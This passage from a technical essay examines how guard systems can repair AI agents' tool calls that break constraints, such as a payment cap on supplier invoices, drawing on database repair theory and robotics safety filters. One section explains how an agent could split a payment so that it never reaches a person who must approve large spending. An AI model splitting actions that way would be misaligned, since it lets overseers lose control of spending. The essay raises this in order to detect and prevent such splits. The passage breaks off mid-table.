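| Equal cuts | $4,333.33 | $3,333.33 | $2,333.33 | $10,000 (rounded) | None |
| Cut A only | $3,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | B and C |
| Cut B only | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | A and C |
| Cut C only | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | A and B |
| Drop A | $0 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 | B and C |
| Drop B | $5,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $8,000 | A and C |
| Drop C | $5,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $9,000 | A and B |

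Reducing the payment for invoice C settles the same two invoices as dropping it, and also pays $1,000 towards C. Whether that part payment is worth making depends on facts about Acme, and can't be worked out from the amounts alone. If Acme charges interest on what is outstanding, the part payment saves a little money. If Acme's accounts system can't match a payment that is smaller than the invoice, someone will have to trace it, and it would be simpler to pay all of C tomorrow.

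Equal cuts are hard to defend here. Acme gets the same $10,000 as it would if only one invoice were cut, but three invoices stay open instead of one. Equal cuts would make more sense if the limit covered three different suppliers and the principal wanted to treat them alike.

Sometimes no value change is possible. Bertossi and colleagues note that a database may have no fix when only some attributes can change. If Acme refused payments under $2,000, for example, the guard could not cut C to the $1,000 that remains after A and B, so it would have to cut a different invoice or drop C.

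### The nearest safe action in robotics

Control engineers have a similar problem. A robot's controller proposes an action u, such as a set of motor forces, and a program called a safety filter replaces it if it is unsafe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write the filter's task as

minimise ½‖ũ − u‖² over ũ, subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0,

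where x is the robot's current state and s expresses the safety constraints. The filter leaves a safe action unchanged and moves an unsafe one to the closest safe one. Since at least 2018, researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, have built this step into the last layer of a neural network. The equal cuts to Acme's invoices are the solution to the same problem, with u = (5,000, 4,000, 3,000).

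Engineers often express safety with a control barrier function, h, which is zero or more in safe states. In the version for systems that act in discrete steps, the filter requires

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(current state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1,

so the safety margin can shrink by at most a fraction γ at each step. If h is the money left under the daily limit, γ = 1 gives constraint 2 itself. With γ = ½, each payment could use at most half of what remained.

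The nearest safe action is unique if the set of safe actions is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. If two safe actions were equally near, the point halfway between them would also be safe and would be nearer than either. Markgraf and colleagues assume convexity for this reason. The argument also relies on Euclidean distance. The daily limit gives a convex set, but minimising the total cut still leaves infinitely many solutions, because the point halfway between two solutions has the same total cut.

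If a robot is heading for the middle of a pillar, passing on the left and passing on the right may be equally small corrections, but the point halfway between them is inside the pillar. In *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*, Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026) treat the safe region as a union of convex pieces, such as the areas beyond each side of an obstacle. At each step, their filter selects a piece based on the robot's current position, then finds the nearest action for which the next position satisfies that piece's constraint. If several pieces tie, any of them is acceptable.

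The invoices have the same structure if the principal wants at least two of them paid in full. The permitted set then has three separate pieces, one for each pair of invoices. The nearest point in each piece cuts the payment on the remaining invoice by $2,000, so the three points tie. A robot's filter can break a tie arbitrarily because it only has to guarantee safety and every option is safe, but the principal may care a lot about which invoice isn't paid in full.

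Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, argue that the nearest safe action is often not the best one, because Euclidean distance ignores long-term performance. Their filter penalizes changes more heavily in directions where the expected long-term reward falls quickly. If the reward is exactly quadratic around the proposed action, and that action would be the best one without constraints, the filter finds the best safe action. Otherwise, under some smoothness assumptions, they bound how much reward it can lose. In their simulations of a small drone, the filter kept the drone safe and lost less performance than a filter that used Euclidean distance.

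Weights of this kind don't solve the invoice problem. If a cut to A or B is weighted 100 times as heavily as a cut to C, the solution cuts C by about $1,961 and A and B by about $20 each, so no invoice is settled in full. The same happens with any finite positive weights, because a quadratic penalty is almost zero for the first dollar cut from an invoice. In practice, the first dollar may matter most, because cutting it leaves the invoice open.

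Small corrections can also add up to failure. In a simulation with several obstacles, *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) found three stable resting points away from the goal, where a robot could stay safe but never arrive. After the researchers optimised the controller together with its filter, the remaining unwanted resting points were all unstable, so the robot no longer settled there. Similarly, if a guard moved an agent's hotel booking to the nearest permitted night without moving the flight, each booking would comply with the rules but the traveller would have nowhere to sleep on arrival.

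Markgraf and colleagues also study what they call action aliasing, where a filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. A cap does this with the correct $12,000 payment and the misread $21,000 one. In training, aliasing removes information about how far the system's proposal was from being safe. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. A guard could similarly record the size of each correction, since a large one is more likely to mean that the agent made an error.

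### Which arguments can change?

Measuring distance helps only if nearby values serve the principal about equally well. Amounts and times often meet this condition. A supplier who receives $9,900 instead of $10,000 has most of the money, and a delivery at 3:15 is usually almost as good as one at 3:00. In the invoice example, the best change may be to pay A and B today and move C to tomorrow, provided that tomorrow's limit has room for it.

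Identifiers usually don't meet the condition. In Kaminsky and colleagues' table, Anna is patient 437 and Bill is patient 487. If a clerk misread a form, the one-digit difference helps show which patient was intended. But if a rule forbids an agent's request to prescribe a drug to Anna, prescribing it to Bill instead is not a small correction. The same goes for the recipient of a payment or the file that an agent wants to delete. A guard should not change such arguments, and if one of them is the problem, it should block the action or ask the principal.

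Even a small change to an amount or a time can cross a threshold that makes the action fail. If a venue requires a $500 deposit, $450 may not hold it, and a payment moved by one day can miss its due date. The direction of a change also matters, but a metric gives the same distance for a decrease as for an increase. A principal who asked for $12,000 to go to Acme has, in most cases, accepted that $10,000 of it will go there, but has not agreed to $14,000. So besides a distance, a guard needs a permitted range for each argument, and that range will often extend in only one direction from the original value.

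### Does a value change put words in the principal's mouth?

One objection to changing values is that the guard then acts in the principal's name in a way the principal never chose. Suppose an agent offers $12,000 for a used van, and the guard reduces the offer to $10,000 to meet a cap. The seller receives an offer that neither the principal nor the agent decided to make, and might accept it or sell to someone else. If the guard deletes the offer, the principal can still decide what to say.

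I think this objection is strong for offers, messages and signed forms, because their content is what matters.

The case against changing the value is weaker for the invoices. The principal already owes the money, and a part payment reduces the debt without making a new promise. Deleting the payment has consequences too, since Acme then receives nothing and may infer something from that.

Some guards avoid the problem by never choosing a value. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) passes a call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback, such as the name of a missing parameter. The agent can then retry up to a set limit, after which the guard blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent uses the guard's feedback to decide whether to refuse the task or propose a revised call, which the guard checks again. The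 agent probably knows more than a fixed rule about what the principal wants. But the agent, like the guard, may choose a value that the principal hasn't approved.

*LEANGUARD* answers the objection more directly in how it handles user confirmation. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact proposal and the state of the data at the time, and it can be used only once. Approval of a $12,000 payment therefore doesn't carry over to a $10,000 one. Even after their repair search has edited a call and proved it permissible, the call must go through the ordinary checks again, including any confirmation the policy requires.

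Asking the principal to confirm every change would soon become tiresome. The principal can avoid most of these questions by giving a range in advance, such as "pay up to $12,000 today, and part payments are fine". A guard that then pays $10,000 is still following instructions.

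## When can an action be split to satisfy a constraint?

Lowering the Acme payment to $10,000 leaves $2,000 of the debt unpaid. If the only constraint is constraint 1, which caps each payment at $10,000, a guard can pay the full debt by splitting it into two payments, although the standard measure of change ranks that as the largest correction.

A guard can also split an action to save the permitted parts, without completing the whole action. Suppose an agent tries to book a flight, a hotel and a hire car in one call, and company policy forbids the car. The guard can separate the three bookings and drop only the car, so the traveller still gets the flight and the hotel.

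### Dropping only the forbidden part

The counterpart in database theory is project-join repair, which Wijsen (2006), in *Project-join-repair*, proposed as a way to take rows apart before deleting anything. It addresses the problem from the previous section, that deleting a row also loses its correct values. Wijsen (2022), in *Consistent Query Answering (CQA)*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this loss with a small timetable:

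| Course | Teacher | Hour |
|---|---|---|
| CS402 | D. Maier | Monday 10am |
| CS402 | J. Ullman | Friday 10am |

Each course must have one teacher, so one of the names is wrong. Deleting either row fixes that, but it also removes one of the hours, and there is nothing wrong with the hours. Project-join repair keeps them in three steps:

1. **Project.** Divide the table into two smaller ones. One lists courses with their teachers (CS402 with Maier, CS402 with Ullman), and the other lists courses with their hours (CS402 on Monday, CS402 on Friday).
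2. **Join.** Combine every teacher of a course with every hour of that course. This gives four rows: Maier on Monday, Maier on Friday, Ullman on Monday and Ullman on Friday.
3. **Delete.** Find the set-minimal repairs of the four rows. One keeps both Maier rows and the other keeps both Ullman rows.

CS402 meets on Monday and Friday in both repairs, so both hours are certain and only the teacher is uncertain. With plain deletion, neither hour is certain. Wijsen remarks that the table with Maier at both hours may seem better than the single Maier row, because it preserves the fact that someone teaches CS402 on Friday. Yet it is no closer to the original by any of the usual measures that compare whole rows.

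*Database Consistency* (Chomicki and Fan, 2007) shows that a table with attributes A, B and C can be split into AB and AC without loss if A determines B, meaning that joining the two parts restores the original table. Suppose the table contains (x, y, z′) and (x, y′, z). Joining the two parts produces (x, y, z). If A determines B, then y = y′, so (x, y, z) was already in the table. New rows therefore appear only where the data break the rule that A determines B. If a course could have several teachers, for example, the join might wrongly add that Maier teaches on Fridays.

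Chomicki (2007) points out in *Consistent Query Answering* that existing ways of finding the certain part still apply, because the method's last step is ordinary deletion. Wijsen showed that the extra join can make the certain part tractable to compute.

For example, suppose a university has one such table for lectures and another for labs, and wants to know whether some lecture is certain to clash with some lab. Under plain deletion, keeping one teacher for a course also fixes its hours, so the answer depends on how all the choices combine. Chomicki gives a proof that a question with this structure is coNP-complete. After the join, if the only rule is that each course has one teacher, every hour survives in every repair, so it is enough to compare the two lists of hours.

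Other rules can undo this benefit. In Wijsen's example, a teacher also can't teach two courses at the same hour. If Maier taught CS500 on Friday at 10am, the new row that puts Maier in CS402 at that time would conflict with the CS500 row, and the Friday hour of CS402 would no longer be certain.

Rejecting a tool call that bundles several items also loses the items that were fine, just as deleting a row with several attributes loses the correct values. This is why it helped earlier to write the Acme payment as three facts, one for each invoice.

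The idea of a lossless division also applies here, at least informally, in that carrying out the parts separately should have the same effect as carrying out the whole. Separate payments for A, B and C meet this condition. Sending five colleagues separate copies of an email instead of one group email doesn't quite meet it, because nobody can see who else was told.

### Spreading the invoices over several payments

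The other way to split an action keeps all of the work. If each invoice stays whole, there are five ways to group A ($5,000), B ($4,000) and C ($3,000) into payments. Constraint 1 forbids only the original one, which puts all three together. The other four are:

| Grouping | Payments sent | Number of payments |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; C | $9,000 and $3,000 | 2 |
| A and C; B | $8,000 and $4,000 | 2 |
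| B and C; A | $7,000 and $5,000 | 2 |
| A; B; C | $5,000, $4,000 and $3,000 | 3 |

All four pay Acme the full $12,000. The first three tie at two payments each, the fewest any split can use. This tie matters much less than the ties between deletions, because no invoice stays open under any grouping. The guard can break it with any fixed rule, without asking the principal.

Minimising the number of payments isn't necessarily right either. If the bank charges a fee for each transfer, two payments are cheaper than three. But if Acme pays each invoice separately, it can match each payment to a bill, and a failed transfer affects only one invoice.

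For longer lists, finding the fewest payments is the bin-packing problem, which is NP-hard in general. Ten invoices already have 115,975 possible groupings. Dividing the total by the cap and rounding up gives a lower limit, but the guard can't always reach it. Three invoices of $6,000 total $18,000, which gives a lower limit of two payments, but any two of them together exceed the $10,000 cap, so they need three. Allowing part payments removes this difficulty, and it is the only option when a single invoice exceeds $10,000.

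Under constraint 2, the daily limit of $10,000 per supplier, none of these splits helps. Splitting makes the largest payment smaller but leaves the day's total unchanged, and constraint 2 limits that total. The guard has to combine a split with a change of date, for example by paying A and B today and C tomorrow. The three groupings with two payments are then no longer interchangeable, because one invoice has to wait. If C is due today, A or B should wait instead.

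A delayed payment is also a promise that the system has to keep. By tomorrow, another agent may have used up the limit, or Acme may have withdrawn the invoice. *Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that checks and repairs agents' workflows and can store such promises. Each stored promise has a trigger, a condition, a follow-up action and an expiry date. When the trigger fires, the system must check and record that the promise is due before it can propose the follow-up, which has to pass the same checks as any other action. For invoice C, the system would wait until tomorrow to check tomorrow's limit, counting the payments made by then.

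### When a split defeats the purpose of a constraint

The main objection to automatic splitting is that a cap on single payments doesn't limit total spending if a guard can split payments freely. With a $10,000 cap, for example, a hundred compliant payments can move a million dollars.

Whether splitting a transfer is acceptable depends on why the cap exists. If the bank's system can't process a transfer above $10,000, sending two smaller ones is an ordinary solution. But if the finance department set the cap so that a second person approves large payments, splitting the transfer keeps that person from seeing it. The rule from Hong and colleagues that refunds above $50 require approval has the same weakness. An agent could give a customer $120 in three refunds of $40 without approval.

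People have long split cash transactions to avoid reporting rules. Banks in the United States must report cash transactions over $10,000 to the government. Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324*, a law firm's guide, describes the usual way to avoid a report as breaking a large deposit into several smaller ones.

Congress made this kind of splitting a crime in its own right. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans causing a bank to fail to file a required report, or trying to, "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. According to FindLaw's copy of the section, the maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, but it rises to ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or if the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

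The law doesn't cover the Acme payments, which aren't cash, and the matching figure of $10,000 is a coincidence. The law is still a useful precedent because it deals with a series of actions that each look unremarkable, and whether it applies depends on their purpose. A shop that deposits its takings every evening may stay below the threshold for months without intending to avoid a report.

To tell a harmless split from an evasive one, someone has to know the purpose of the cap, which usually isn't written in the rule. The guard's log will show that it split the payment because the payment exceeded the cap, but the log would be the same if the cap were only a technical limit of the bank's system.

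### Restating the constraint over the total

A simple test can catch the doubtful cases. Treat all the parts as one action and apply the constraint to them again. If c is a per-action constraint and x₁, …, xₖ are the parts, the ordinary check requires c(x₁), …, c(xₖ) to hold. The test also requires

c(x₁ + … + xₖ).

Dropping invoice C and paying A and B separately satisfies the constraint, because the total is $9,000. A split that does everything the original action did always violates it, because the parts add up to the action the constraint forbids.

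Failing the test doesn't make a split wrong, but it does mean that the guard shouldn't send it on its own authority. The guard needs to know from whoever set the constraint that it applies only to single actions. The author could record this in advance as a label on the constraint. Here are some invented examples:

| Constraint | Likely purpose | Does the total matter? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
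| The bank accepts at most $10,000 per transfer | A technical limit | No | Split |
| A search returns at most 100 records per request | To keep each response short | Usually not | Split |
| Payments above $10,000 need a second approval | To have someone check large spending | Yes | Request approval |
| One call may delete at most 100 files | To limit the damage from a mistake | Yes | Ask before splitting |

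One could object that this is too strict, because an author who cares about the total can write a cumulative constraint. Constraint 2 in the invoice example is one, and it prevents any split from sending Acme more than $10,000 in a day. This makes it more plausible that constraint 1 concerns single payments.

This is a reasonable inference when both constraints come from the same author. But many caps were written when only people made payments. For an employee, splitting a payment takes some effort, and a colleague might notice. An agent can do it in a second, which whoever wrote the cap may never have considered. When a cap has no label, it seems safer to assume that it limits the total.

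Applying the test also requires deciding which actions belong together. An agent may split a payment before the guard checks it, by proposing $9,000 and then $3,000 a minute later. A guard that evaluates each payment separately will allow both. Adding up payments by supplier and day, as constraint 2 does, would catch this, but not if the agent spread them over two days. A longer period would catch that too, but it would also combine payments for unrelated orders and block some acceptable ones.

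For agents, it may be better to add up all the payments made under one instruction, such as "pay Acme's invoices", over however long a period. The guard would need a record linking each call to its instruction. This wouldn't catch a principal who deliberately splits an instruction, but then the principal, not the agent, is evading the constraint.

### Parts that don't work alone

Some actions have parts that are useless or harmful without the others. A traveller with a flight but no hotel may be worse off than if they had stayed at home. Moving $500 between two accounts requires a debit from one and a credit to the other. If a guard drops only one of these, the combined balance will be $500 too low or too high.

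Databases handle such cases with atomic transactions, which make either all of a group of changes or none of them. Similarly, when a guard drops part of an action, it should also drop everything that depends on that part. In the travel example, the hotel and the car both depend on the flight. The guard can drop the car alone, but if it drops the flight, it has to drop the hotel and the car too.

Splitting an action is also risky if the parts are useful only when all of them go through. Suppose the principal is buying a van for $12,000, and the guard sends the seller $9,000 and then $3,000. If the daily limit blocks the second payment, the principal has spent $9,000 and has no van. With the Acme invoices, the same failure would only delay payment of invoice C. The guard should therefore check all the parts against all the constraints before it sends the first one.

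Even then, a later part can fail for other reasons. The airline, the hotel and the bank run separate systems, and no single transaction covers them all. The usual solution is to compensate for the steps already completed. If the hotel booking fails, for instance, the system cancels the flight. Chang and Geng trace this approach to work from 1987 on "sagas", which divide a long transaction into steps and let the system compensate for each one afterwards.

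Compensating for an action is not as good as never having taken it, because an airline may keep a fee and a supplier may take weeks to return a payment. So it makes sense to start with the step that is easiest to reverse, such as booking a hotel room with free cancellation before a nonrefundable flight.

Compensation can also cause new damage. Chang and Geng describe a system that reverses a reservation for a bundle of goods and issues a refund, although other items in the bundle have already shipped and still depend on that reservation. Mnemosyne rejects any compensation that would leave active steps depending on something that no longer exists.

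The system applies this rule as part of a broader check. It treats every action that a language model generates as a proposal, which ordinary code compares with a declared set of constraints and with the current state, excluding steps that the system has since reversed. Only accepted proposals enter the permanent log, and the system calls outside services after that.

This check is separate from atomicity, which ensures that the parts of an accepted plan succeed or fail together but not that the plan contains the right parts. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, a father is supposed to pick up Grandma on his way home from the airport. His flight is late, so an agent rearranges the drives and leaves out Grandma's pickup. An ordinary transaction layer would accept the new schedule because it is well formed, but Mnemosyne rejects it because it drops an earlier commitment without dealing with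 it.

Chang and Geng compared Mnemosyne's checks with conventional ones in Temporal, software that many companies use to run long workflows. They submitted one valid repair and three harmful proposals, including a compensation that left another step without something it needed. Temporal accepted all four with conventional checks, but only the valid repair when Mnemosyne's checks were added. The test had only four cases, and Chang and Geng chose the three harmful ones to represent problems that conventional checks don't look for. They also say that application developers could write such checks themselves. The comparison is better evidence that the checks work as designed than of how often real agents need them.

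In a small trial, Chang and Geng interrupted ten workflows partway through and asked four language models to respond to each interruption. Mnemosyne accepted 24 of the 40 proposed responses and rejected 16. None of the accepted responses left a step without something it depended on.

When one part of a plan fails, changing only what depends on it can also be a much smaller correction than replanning everything. In six simulated factory schedules with a broken machine, Chang and Geng's local repair changed 7.2 operations on average, while full replanning changed 59.8. However, the fully replanned schedules finished sooner.

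Mnemosyne's guarantees cover only the constraints that someone has declared. If nobody has recorded that the hotel depends on the flight, the system will let an agent cancel the flight and keep the hotel.

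## How can a system tell which correction the principal would want?

A guard can check whether a correction is permitted and measure its size, but that may not be enough to identify the one the principal wants. Several corrections may be equally small, or the principal may want one much larger than the smallest.

### A small repair that gets a building wrong

*Selective Retrieval Routing for Multi-Violation Knowledge Graph Repair* (Lin, Fierro and colleagues, 2027) gives an example from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The graph represents a building's ventilation system. A constraint requires every zone to connect to exactly one air-handling unit, and the connection for one zone is missing. A method that minimises edits would add a single link between the unit's outlet and the zone's inlet, which satisfies the constraint. But the building's equipment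 schedule lists another device on the path, a box that varies the flow of air, so the correct repair adds the box, its connection points and the links between them. Nothing in the graph or the constraint shows that this larger repair is needed.

Lin and colleagues also measured how often a language model finds the intended repair. They introduced errors into valid graphs of two buildings, a small prototype and a real laboratory, so the correct repair in each of the 480 cases was to undo the errors. An agent tried to repair each case twice, once with only the graph and its constraints, and once with access to a second agent that could search the building's documents.

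Of the 960 runs, all but 6 ended with a graph that satisfied every constraint. The edits themselves were much less accurate. Lin and colleagues scored them by

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the agent's edits that were correct and R is the share of the correct edits that the agent made. A perfect repair scores 1. Without the documents, the scores for the six groups of cases ranged from 0.49 to 0.66.

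The scores show that a repair can pass every check and still differ a lot from the intended one. They don't measure how often the smallest repair is the wrong one, because the agent wasn't trying to make the fewest edits. The scoring is also strict, since an edit counts as wrong unless it undoes an introduced error, even if it would describe the building equally well.

In the laboratory, access to the documents improved 77 of 80 cases about facts that engineers usually write down, such as what a sensor measures, but made 67 of 80 cases worse when the errors concerned structures that exist only in the graph. In one of these, a damper had lost the link to its connection point. Without the documents, the agent searched for "Damper 14" and found the right point. With them, it read that the damper was attached to a return-air duct, searched for the duct instead, found nothing and created a new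 connection point.

When Lin and colleagues asked a language model whether the documents would help with a given group of errors, it answered yes at least 99% of the time. A simple statistical model trained on the results of earlier repairs predicted this better, and using it to decide beat never consulting the documents in five of the six groups of cases. A guard that reads the principal's emails to find out which invoice matters could have the same problem. The emails might identify the invoice or distract from it, and the guard may be unable to predict which.

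### Protecting the answers that matter

Database theory has several ways to state intent formally. Fröhlich, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Logic-Based Framework for Database Repairs*, let the user name queries whose answers a repair must keep. Write Ans(D, φ) for the answers to query φ in database D. If φ is protected, a repair D′ must satisfy

Ans(D, φ) ⊆ Ans(D′, φ),

so every old answer is still an answer. A user can also protect a query in the other direction, with Ans(D′, φ) ⊆ Ans(D, φ), so that no new answers appear. Protecting "Who receives money?" in this direction would stop a guard from meeting Acme's daily limit by sending $3,000 to a different company.

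Other queries can be "soft", meaning that their answers should change as little as possible. In one example, a department must close a course, find a teacher for another, and take one teacher off a course that already has another teacher. Several assignments are protected, and the soft queries concern the largest number of courses any teacher has, which is two in the original timetable. One repair moves the teacher who was taken off a course to the course that needs one. Giving that course to someone who already has two would change just as many facts, but it would raise the largest load to three, so it doesn't count as a repair. The distance between two timetables depends only on what the user cares about, not on how many facts change.

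In the invoice example, the natural query to protect is "Which invoices does this pay in full?" For the agent's proposal, the answer is A, B and C. Constraint 1 caps each payment at $10,000, so only splitting preserves that answer. Deleting a payment or lowering its amount would leave at least one invoice open.

Under constraint 2, the daily limit of $10,000, no correction that day can keep the answer, because the invoices total $12,000. Fröhlich and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the constraints are consistent with each other, because they may still conflict with the protected answers. A guard that finds no repair exists knows that the principal has to give something up, and can then look for a weaker condition to protect. For example, if the principal only insists on paying C, the guard can drop either A or B.

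Fröhlich and colleagues also restrict repairs to values that already occur in the data, unless someone supplies new ones in advance. A guard that followed this rule could not invent a recipient. But if $12,000 were the only amount in the proposal, the guard could not pay $9,000 until someone added that figure to the permitted values.

### Ranking the items that can't all stay

Protection is all or nothing, but a principal may want every invoice paid and still care about some more than others. Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski (2009), in *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases*, let the user state priorities between conflicting facts. Writing x ≻ y means that x should be kept rather than y when both belong to the same conflict, typically because x is more recent, comes from a more reliable source or has a preferred value. The priorities must not form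 a cycle.

Suppose invoice C is overdue, so C ≻ A and C ≻ B. Under constraint 2, the repairs by deletion are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Replacing B with C turns {A, B} into {A, C}, which is better by the stated priorities, so the guard rules out {A, B}. The other two remain because no priority ranks A against B. Both contain C, so C should be paid today, although the guard can't yet determine whether to pay A or B with it.

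The comparison is less obvious when two repairs differ in several facts. *Inconsistency Handling in Prioritized Databases with Universal Constraints* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2023) gives definitions that are simple when repairs can only delete facts. Let R be a repair and B a different set of facts that the constraints permit.

- B is a Pareto improvement on R if a single fact in B \ R has priority over every fact in R \ B.
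- B is a global improvement on R if every fact in R \ B is outranked by some fact in B \ R, which need not be the same fact each time.

A repair is Pareto-optimal if it has no Pareto improvement, and globally optimal if it has no global improvement. Every Pareto improvement is also a global improvement, so global optimality rules out every repair that Pareto optimality does, and possibly more.

Staworko and colleagues show the difference with a table of managers. This is the part of it that matters:

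| Manager | Department | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | IT | $40,000 |
| Mary | PR | $50,000 |
| Ken | IT | $60,000 |
| Ken | PR | $50,000 |

Each manager runs one department and each department has one manager. Either Mary runs PR and Ken runs IT, or the other way round. The user assumes that managers don't take a pay cut when they move, so the row with the higher salary has priority for each person, which favours Mary in PR and Ken in IT. Switching to that arrangement is a global improvement because each new row outranks the old row for the same person, but it isn't a Pareto improvement because no new row outranks both old ones. Staworko and colleagues note that the reasons for ruling out the other arrangement may seem insufficient, since the user never said who should run which department.

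Suppose an agent's draft plan includes flights on Monday and Tuesday and hotel rooms for both nights, but the rules allow only one flight and one room, on the same date. The principal prefers the Tuesday flight to the Monday flight and the Tuesday room to the Monday room. Global optimality selects only the Tuesday trip, while Pareto optimality also accepts the Monday trip, even though the principal likes both parts of it less. For denial constraints, checking global optimality is coNP-complete and checking Pareto optimality takes polynomial time, but the difference hardly matters with four bookings, so global optimality seems the better choice here.

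If the user ranks every pair of conflicting facts, exactly one repair is left. A guard can find it by going through the facts in order of priority and keeping each one that doesn't conflict with those already kept. Ranking the invoices by size, A ≻ B ≻ C, gives {A, B}. This repair pays Acme the most, $9,000, but drops C, the overdue invoice. A complete ranking can still be wrong, so getting a single answer doesn't show that it is the repair the user wants.

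Priorities can also matter more than the number of changes. *Incremental, inconsistency-resilient reasoning over Description Logic Abox streams* (2026) uses repairs that remove several low-priority facts to save one high-priority fact. If invoice A were for $9,000 and had the highest priority, such a repair would have the agent pay A and postpone B and C.

Principals won't want to rank invoices one by one, so it makes sense to generate priorities from general rules, as *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (2025) does. But when rules conflict, someone has to decide which takes precedence. For example, "overdue invoices first" gives C ≻ A, while "larger invoices first" gives A ≻ C, and together they form a cycle.

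Bienvenu and Bourgaux extend priorities to facts missing from the database. This solves the earlier problem in which forging an approval was as small a change as cancelling the payment that required it. The conflict is between the payment and the absence of an approval. If the absence has priority, the only optimal repair is to cancel the payment.

### Letting the constraint's author list the fixes

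The author of a constraint can also say directly how to resolve a violation. An active integrity constraint lists conditions that must not all hold, followed by the permitted fixes. Caroprese and Truszczyński (2010), in *Active Integrity Constraints and Revision Programming*, write it as

L₁, …, Lₘ ⊃ α₁ | … | αₖ,

where each L is a condition and each α adds or removes a fact so as to make one of the conditions false. For the daily limit, with C overdue, the author could write

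A, B, C ⊃ −A | −B.

If all three payments are in the plan, the guard may remove A or B. Removing C would also satisfy the limit, but it isn't on the list. The priorities C ≻ A and C ≻ B would give the same result, which is an instance of a general equivalence proved by Bienvenu and Bourgaux. They translate priorities into active constraints by listing, for each conflict, the removal of every item that has no priority over another item in that conflict. The Pareto-optimal repairs are then exactly the "founded" ones.

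A repair is founded if, for every change in it, some rule lists that change as a fix and all the rule's other conditions hold once the repair is complete. Removing A is founded because B and C are still in the plan afterwards, so putting A back would violate the limit again.

Support can be circular, as an example by Cruz-Filipe, Engrácia and colleagues, in *Computing Repairs from Active Integrity Constraints*, shows. Their facts are just letters, but the example works well as a trip. An agent proposes a flight and a hotel without insurance, and there are four rules:

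| Situation | Permitted fix |
|---|---|
| Flight without hotel | Cancel the flight |
| Hotel without flight | Cancel the hotel |
| Flight without insurance | Add insurance |
| Hotel without insurance | Add insurance |

The proposal violates only the two insurance rules, and both specify adding insurance as the correction. But cancelling the whole trip is also a founded repair, because the flight and hotel cancellations support each other, even though no rule prescribes a cancellation when insurance is missing.

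Justified repairs exclude changes that support only each other. Starting from the facts that the repair leaves unchanged, the rules must require each change, step by step. If the guard keeps the flight and the hotel, the rules require it to add insurance, so that repair is justified. Cancelling both is not justified, because the only unchanged fact is the lack of insurance, which doesn't by itself require either cancellation.

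The stricter test can also reject a sensible repair. Suppose the first two rules still apply but the insurance rules don't, and the flight and hotel together exceed the budget, for which the listed fix is to cancel the flight. The hotel must then be cancelled too. Cancelling both is the only way to satisfy the rules, but it isn't justified, because the budget rule supports cancelling the flight only if the hotel is kept. Bienvenu and Bourgaux mention the criticism that justified repairs exclude some reasonable changes.

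When different people write the rules, the guard may have no founded repair. Suppose the bank's rule is to drop C when the daily limit is exceeded, and the finance department's rule is to put C back whenever it is missing, because it is overdue. Paying A and C, or B and C, would satisfy both constraints. But no rule lists dropping A or B, so neither repair is founded. Caroprese and Truszczyński give a similar case and conclude that a policy for choosing repairs may be impossible to carry out, even when the constraints are consistent.

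An agent's constraints also often come from someone other than the principal. A bank can say which ways of meeting its limit it will accept, but it doesn't know which invoice the principal would rather postpone. A list of fixes is therefore more useful for ruling out unacceptable corrections than for choosing the best acceptable one. The list may not even express what its writer meant, since Bienvenu and Bourgaux show that small sets of active constraints can behave in ways that were probably unintended. They call for more user-friendly ways to state such preferences.

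### Where the preferences come from

All these methods can apply a preference, but it has to come from somewhere, most obviously the request itself. "Pay Acme's invoices" shows that the principal wants all three paid, which is enough to choose a split under constraint 1 but not to decide which invoice should wait under constraint 2.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context don't determine a single sequence of actions. The same request can therefore be underspecified in some contexts but not others. "Pay Acme's invoices" is a complete instruction on a day with no limit, but the limit makes it incomplete. Rereading the request won't help, because the principal probably wasn't thinking of the limit when making the request.

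Standing instructions, such as "pay overdue invoices first", are more useful here. The principal gives them deliberately, a guard can turn them into priorities, and anyone can check afterwards whether the guard followed them. But they depend on someone having foreseen the situation. For example, if C is overdue because the principal disputes it, the instruction gives the wrong answer.

A system can also look at the principal's past choices. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes a user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car. The three tool calls have no arguments in common, but together they suggest the user prefers affordable options. The paper introduces a benchmark of 4,695 such problems, drawn from 459 histories.

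Past behaviour is weaker evidence than an instruction, because the record doesn't include the reasons behind it. A principal who paid small invoices first may have done so only because cash was short that year. The record may also include the guard's own corrections. If a guard has dropped Acme's smallest invoice five times and nobody objected, a system that learns from the record could infer that the principal prefers this.

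### How well do language models guess?

When none of these sources gives an answer, a language model can guess from whatever the principal has said. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the guard's problem. An agent searches a catalogue for a car, but no car meets all the user's requirements, so the agent has to drop one. In each of the 122 cases, a short description of the user, written by GPT-5, implies how much each requirement matters. The right answer is to drop the least important requirement, as determined by hidden weights.

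In one group of 40 cases, the user has four requirements besides a basic description of the car, and dropping any one of them gives at least one match. Counting changes can't distinguish the four options, and a random choice would be right a quarter of the time. The table shows how often each method dropped the right requirement:

| How the agent chose | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
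| A solver-style search for a minimal change | 10% | 0% | 0% |
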